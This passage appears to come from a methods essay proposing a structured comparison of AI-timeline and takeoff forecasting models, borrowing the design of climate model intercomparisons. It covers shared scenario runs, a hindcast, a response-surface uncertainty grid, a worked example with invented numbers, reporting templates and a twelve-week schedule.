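In the "feedback off" run, teams should freeze AI's contribution to AI research at its present level and keep everything else the same. Kwa estimates that AI had automated 25 to 50 percent of AI research by January 2026, which in his model speeds up the work by 1.33 to 2 times, so removing this help altogether would give slower progress than researchers observe today. The run is worth including because this effect was the largest single item in the AI Futures Project's explanation of the five-year change in its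 own forecast. Biological Anchors, the Direct Approach and Whitfill and colleagues' model have no such feedback, so their results would be the same as on the shared path.

The jump is artificial, like the sudden ocean warming in AIMIP, which Henn describes as physically unlikely but useful for seeing how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. It should raise the ability of AI systems without adding to the computing available for experiments. In Davidson's model, a tenfold jump covers a quarter of the distance between automating 20 percent of tasks and automating all of them. In Kwa's model, it would raise automation from 50 percent to between 63 and 82 percent, depending on how steep his curve is. Teams would then track the ratio of effective compute in this run to effective compute on the shared path. If AI doesn't speed up research, the ratio stays at exactly ten. If it does, the ratio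 grows, and its size after five years is a simple measure of how strong the feedback is.

Gillingham and colleagues considered a similar test, a single pulse of carbon emissions, and dropped it because the pulse had essentially no effect. Organisers should try the jump on two models before asking every team to run it.

### The hindcast

Each team gets only data up to the end of 2024 and forecasts 2025 and 2026. Two years are enough to tell some assumptions apart. A task horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in that time, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. For late 2026, organisers may only be able to record that the horizon exceeded 16 hours, since METR considers higher estimates unreliable.

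METR's horizon series did not exist at the end of 2024, so organisers would have to build a file of the AI systems released by then, using METR's later measurements. This would give the teams a little information that was not available at the time.

Hindsight is harder to remove from this exercise than from AIMIP, whose organisers could withhold the later weather records. Many parameters in AI forecasting models are personal judgements by people who remember 2025. Teams should therefore write down a rule that turns data into parameter values, and somebody outside the team should apply it to the old data. Davidson's model and Biological Anchors are easier to test, because their developers published parameter values before 2025.

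Organisers can score spending, computing power, task horizons and productivity growth, but not research automation, which matters most for takeoff. Luck would decide much of any ranking based on a handful of outcomes over two years, so they should use the scores to find errors and not publish a league table.

### The grid and response-surface method

The six runs test each model at a few points, but readers also need to know how uncertain the forecasts are. Every team could measure this by running thousands of random simulations, but some climate models were too slow for that. Gillingham and colleagues found a four-step method that needs less computation.

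1. Each team ran its own model on a grid. The three inputs were population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles). Each input took five values centred on the team's own baseline, which made 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs.
2. The organisers fitted a simple formula, called a response surface, to each model's results, so that they could estimate the model's output for any inputs without running it again:

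$$Y = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \beta_i u_i + \sum_{i \le j} \gamma_{ij}\, u_i u_j$$

Here $Y$ is an output such as the temperature in 2100, each $u_i$ is the change in one input from the team's baseline, and the other symbols are coefficients to estimate. With three inputs there are only ten coefficients.

3. Separately, the organisers built one probability distribution for each input. They took population growth from existing projections and climate sensitivity from a published study. For productivity growth they surveyed economists and got 13 complete answers.
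4. They drew a million values from each distribution and passed them through all six surfaces. Each model then had its own distribution of results, and all the distributions reflected the same uncertainty about the inputs.

The surfaces explained more than 99.5 percent of the variation in temperature. Gillingham and colleagues also ran a million full simulations of one model and compared them with the shortcut. The averages differed by 0.3 percent and the standard deviations by 1.2 percent, but for economic damage from climate change they differed by 7 and 44 percent.

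Their main finding was that uncertainty about the three inputs mattered more than differences between the models. For warming by 2100, the total standard deviation was 0.95 degrees Celsius, while the standard deviation of the six models' averages was only 0.26. The spread between models would therefore have understated the uncertainty almost fourfold. The paper reports that model differences explain 26 percent of the uncertainty, but that figure is a ratio of standard deviations. They explain only about 7 percent of the variance.

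The exception was the social cost of carbon, the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Differences between models accounted for 80 percent of its standard deviation, or 64 percent of its variance. Only three of the models calculate it, and one of them assumes much lower damages than the other two. In this respect, AI forecasts may well be closer to the social cost of carbon than to temperature. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the models' central temperature projections agreed because teams had revised them after earlier comparisons, and AI modellers have never taken part in such a comparison.

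### Three inputs for AI models

Gillingham and colleagues chose inputs that have a large effect, that every model can vary without breaking its structure, and that a probability distribution can describe. Growth in computing power and growth in algorithmic efficiency meet these conditions reasonably well. Kwa's two main uncertainties about timelines are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks AI can do. The third input should therefore be the distance to a milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

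| Input | Five grid values | Source of the distribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | The team's rate, and 0.15 and 0.3 orders a year above and below it | Past growth and company spending plans | Mostly evidence |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | The team's rate, and 0.1 and 0.2 orders a year above and below it | Published estimates | Evidence and judgement |
| Distance to the milestone | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the team's estimate | Survey that includes sceptics | Judgement |

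Teams would change the distance by percentages, because fixed steps could make it negative. Compute-based modellers would change the training requirement, and Kwa would change the level of effective compute at which AI automates half of research. The AI Futures Project could change the time horizon that an automated coder needs. For takeoff forecasts, the distance should run from 20 to 90 percent automation of AI research, and teams whose models include feedback should vary its strength as a fourth input.

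Organisers need the input distributions before they design the grid. Gillingham and colleagues designed the grid first, and their highest value for productivity growth turned out to be only the 83rd percentile of the distribution, so they had to extrapolate above it. In the model they checked, the formula they used to extrapolate overestimated warming at very high growth, because that model's economy runs out of fossil fuels.

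The outputs of AI models probably bend more sharply. A small change in the difficulty factor or the returns to research can make growth explosive, which a quadratic formula can't fit. A milestone that never arrives also has no date to fit. Organisers could instead fit the surface to one divided by the waiting time, which is zero in that case. They should also ask for ten extra runs at random points and check the formula against them. If it fits them poorly, they should use the model itself, which is practical for fast models such as Kwa's.

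Growth in computing power and growth in algorithms may also be correlated, as they are in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If their growth rates have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.22 when they are independent and 0.30 when they are perfectly correlated. In the climate study, even a perfect correlation between population and productivity growth changed the spread of temperatures by only 9 percent in the one model tested. The organisers of the AI exercise should publish results for both cases.

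The method helps in a fast-moving field because, when new data change the distribution for computing growth, organisers can pass the new values through the existing surfaces in an afternoon without any team rerunning its model. A team's surfaces become useless once it changes its equations, so each surface needs the same version number as its model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two models forecast when AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The forecasts start in January 2027, and all the numbers are invented.

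Model A is compute-based. The milestone needs 4 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and algorithms add 0.4 orders a year. If computing power grows by $c$ orders a year, the waiting time in years is

$$t_A = \frac{4}{c + 0.4}$$

Model B extends the task horizon, which is now 16 hours. The horizon doubles every four months when computing power grows by 0.6 orders a year, and proportionally more slowly otherwise. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.38 doublings, so

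$$t_B = 3.38 \times \frac{4}{12} \times \frac{0.6}{c}$$

Team A assumes $c = 0.3$ and team B assumes $c = 0.6$.

| Run | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 5.7 years | 1.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Shared growth of 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Growth halved to 0.3 from January 2028 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Tenfold jump in January 2027, with growth of 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The two teams' forecasts are 4.6 years apart. If both teams use 0.6 for the computing power assumption, the gap falls to 2.9 years, so team A's lower value accounts for about 1.7 years of it. If both used 0.3, the gap would be 3.5 years, so the split depends on which value the organisers choose.

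Halving the growth of computing delays model A by 1.3 years and model B by only about seven weeks. Model B is more sensitive to computing, since its algorithms slow down too, but its delay is short because it has nearly reached the milestone by 2028. The delay alone would mislead organisers about which model is more sensitive, so teams should also report how fast progress is in each year.

To fill in the last row, model B's team must also say how much of the past growth in horizons came from algorithms, because the model is about computing power. If algorithms added 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, as in model A, the horizon doubles three times for each order of magnitude of effective compute. The jump then raises the horizon from 16 to 128 hours at once. Both models gain exactly one year, because AI doesn't speed up research in either.

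The same information explains the 2.9-year difference. At three doublings per order, model B needs 1.1 orders of effective compute to reach the milestone, and model A needs 4. With effective compute growing by one order a year, the 2.9 extra orders take 2.9 years. The disagreement is therefore about one number, the distance to the milestone, and not about the equations, as it first appeared. The teams could now debate that number.

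A shared distribution for $c$ shows how much the distance matters. Suppose $c$ is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. Model A then gives an average wait of 4.2 years, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and Model B gives 1.3 years, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Differences between the two models make up about 77 percent of the total variance, the opposite of the climate result for temperature, so better forecasts of computing power would hardly help these two teams agree.

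### What each team reports

Every submission would use the same file, with years in rows and runs in columns, and a short form. The file would hold complete simulated paths. For timeline and takeoff models, each path gives

- effective compute, as a multiple of its level at the start of the round
- the growth rate of software efficiency
- the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, with the years when it passes 20 and 90 percent
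- the 80 percent task horizon, with the year when it passes one month.

Economic models report GDP growth, TFP growth, the labour share, employment and compute investment, and any team can leave an entry blank.

Each team uses the form to report the model's version, the person who ran it, the source of each important input and the parameter changes behind each shared run. Teams also report their own belief next to the model's result, because the two often differ and a summary needs both to be accurate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave late 2030 for an automated coder, while his own median was mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. The model also gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, which he raised to 60 percent.

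### A twelve-week round

AI models and the data behind them change within months, so a round should take about twelve weeks, and the exercise should run twice a year. The epidemic modellers' five weeks would be too short for teams that have to convert parameters for the first time. Twelve weeks is a judgement, and a first round may well overrun.

| Weeks | Organisers | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the data and publish definitions | Check the definitions against their code |
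| 2–3 | Collect sealed forecasts | Submit their own forecasts |
| 4 | Release the shared inputs as a file | Do one trial run and report problems |
| 5–7 | Publish answers to questions | Do the shared-path, halved-growth, feedback and jump runs |
| 8 | Open all submissions and compare them | Discuss the differences on a call |
| 9–10 | Check corrections | Fix errors and log every change |
| 11–12 | Publish the data and the summary | Review the summary and write any dissent |

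The exercise includes a trial run in week 4 because of a problem in the climate study. Teams that changed a model's climate sensitivity also had to change how quickly it warmed. The organisers noticed this only after the second round of runs and had to let each team handle it in its own way, which added to the differences between the models.

Teams would do the hindcast between rounds, once for each version of their model. The grid should wait for the second round, so that organisers have the months between rounds to collect the input distributions. Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. Each round could include a few such questions, which the organisers could score a year later.

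### A version for three or four teams

A smaller exercise could start with models that outsiders can already run. Whitfill and colleagues have a web app that turns any path for computing power into a path for the task horizon. The AI Futures Project has an interactive website, and Kwa has published his code. Anyone can adjust Davidson's model in a browser, according to the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

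One coordinator could run each of the four models three times, once with its own forecast, once with a shared path and once with halved growth, for twelve results in total. The developers would then have two weeks to correct the settings, and the whole project would take about six weeks. The AI Futures Model would be comparable with all the others, since it produces both a task horizon, like Whitfill and colleagues' model, and a measure of automation, like Kwa's and Davidson's. If there is room for only three models, organisers should drop Kwa's, because he derived it from the AI Futures Model.

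Small comparisons have precedents. RoSE, an earlier comparison listed in Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues' 2015 climate project presentation, *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change*, used three models and varied population, productivity and resources. AIMIP also limited its first phase to the atmosphere so that more groups could take part.

A small grid would need only three values of each input. That gives 27 runs for ten coefficients, leaving 17 degrees of freedom to check how well the formula fits. The twelve results would show whether teams can follow the definitions, which organisers need to know before they seek funding. Four models can't represent the range of expert opinion, and none of these four comes from an economist who expects modest effects.

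### Whether the models are mature enough to compare

A critic could accept this protocol and still think it comes too early. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a fairly reliable signal but give low ratings to specific dates and economic impact forecasts. They raise the possibility that AGI forecasting is what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers don't yet agree on the right questions or on what counts as evidence. If so, the exercise would break guesses into components and make them look like measurements.

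The exercise could also affect the outcomes it forecasts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. If a respected body published a year for full automation of AI research, companies and investors might treat it as a schedule.

AIMIP is the best precedent for comparing models early. Several groups had produced stable AI climate models for only about two years when Henn's team and others compared them. The comparison exposed weaknesses the groups needed to know about while they were still designing their models. But AIMIP could check its models against 46 years of weather, whereas AI forecasters have no data against which to check a predicted date for full automation.

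That difference is a good reason not to publish a headline date, and the protocol doesn't produce one. It is a weaker reason not to compare the models, because governments and companies already use these forecasts, and people will keep comparing them whether or not anyone runs them on the same inputs. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that forecasting in an unsettled field may be most useful for bringing out the assumptions that divide people. In the worked example, the comparison traced a gap of several years to two numbers but didn't show which team was right.

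The critic could still be right. If two people who run the same model independently get results that differ about as much as the results of different models, the models are too loosely specified to compare. The organisers should then cancel the next round and spend the money on measuring algorithmic progress and the automation of research.
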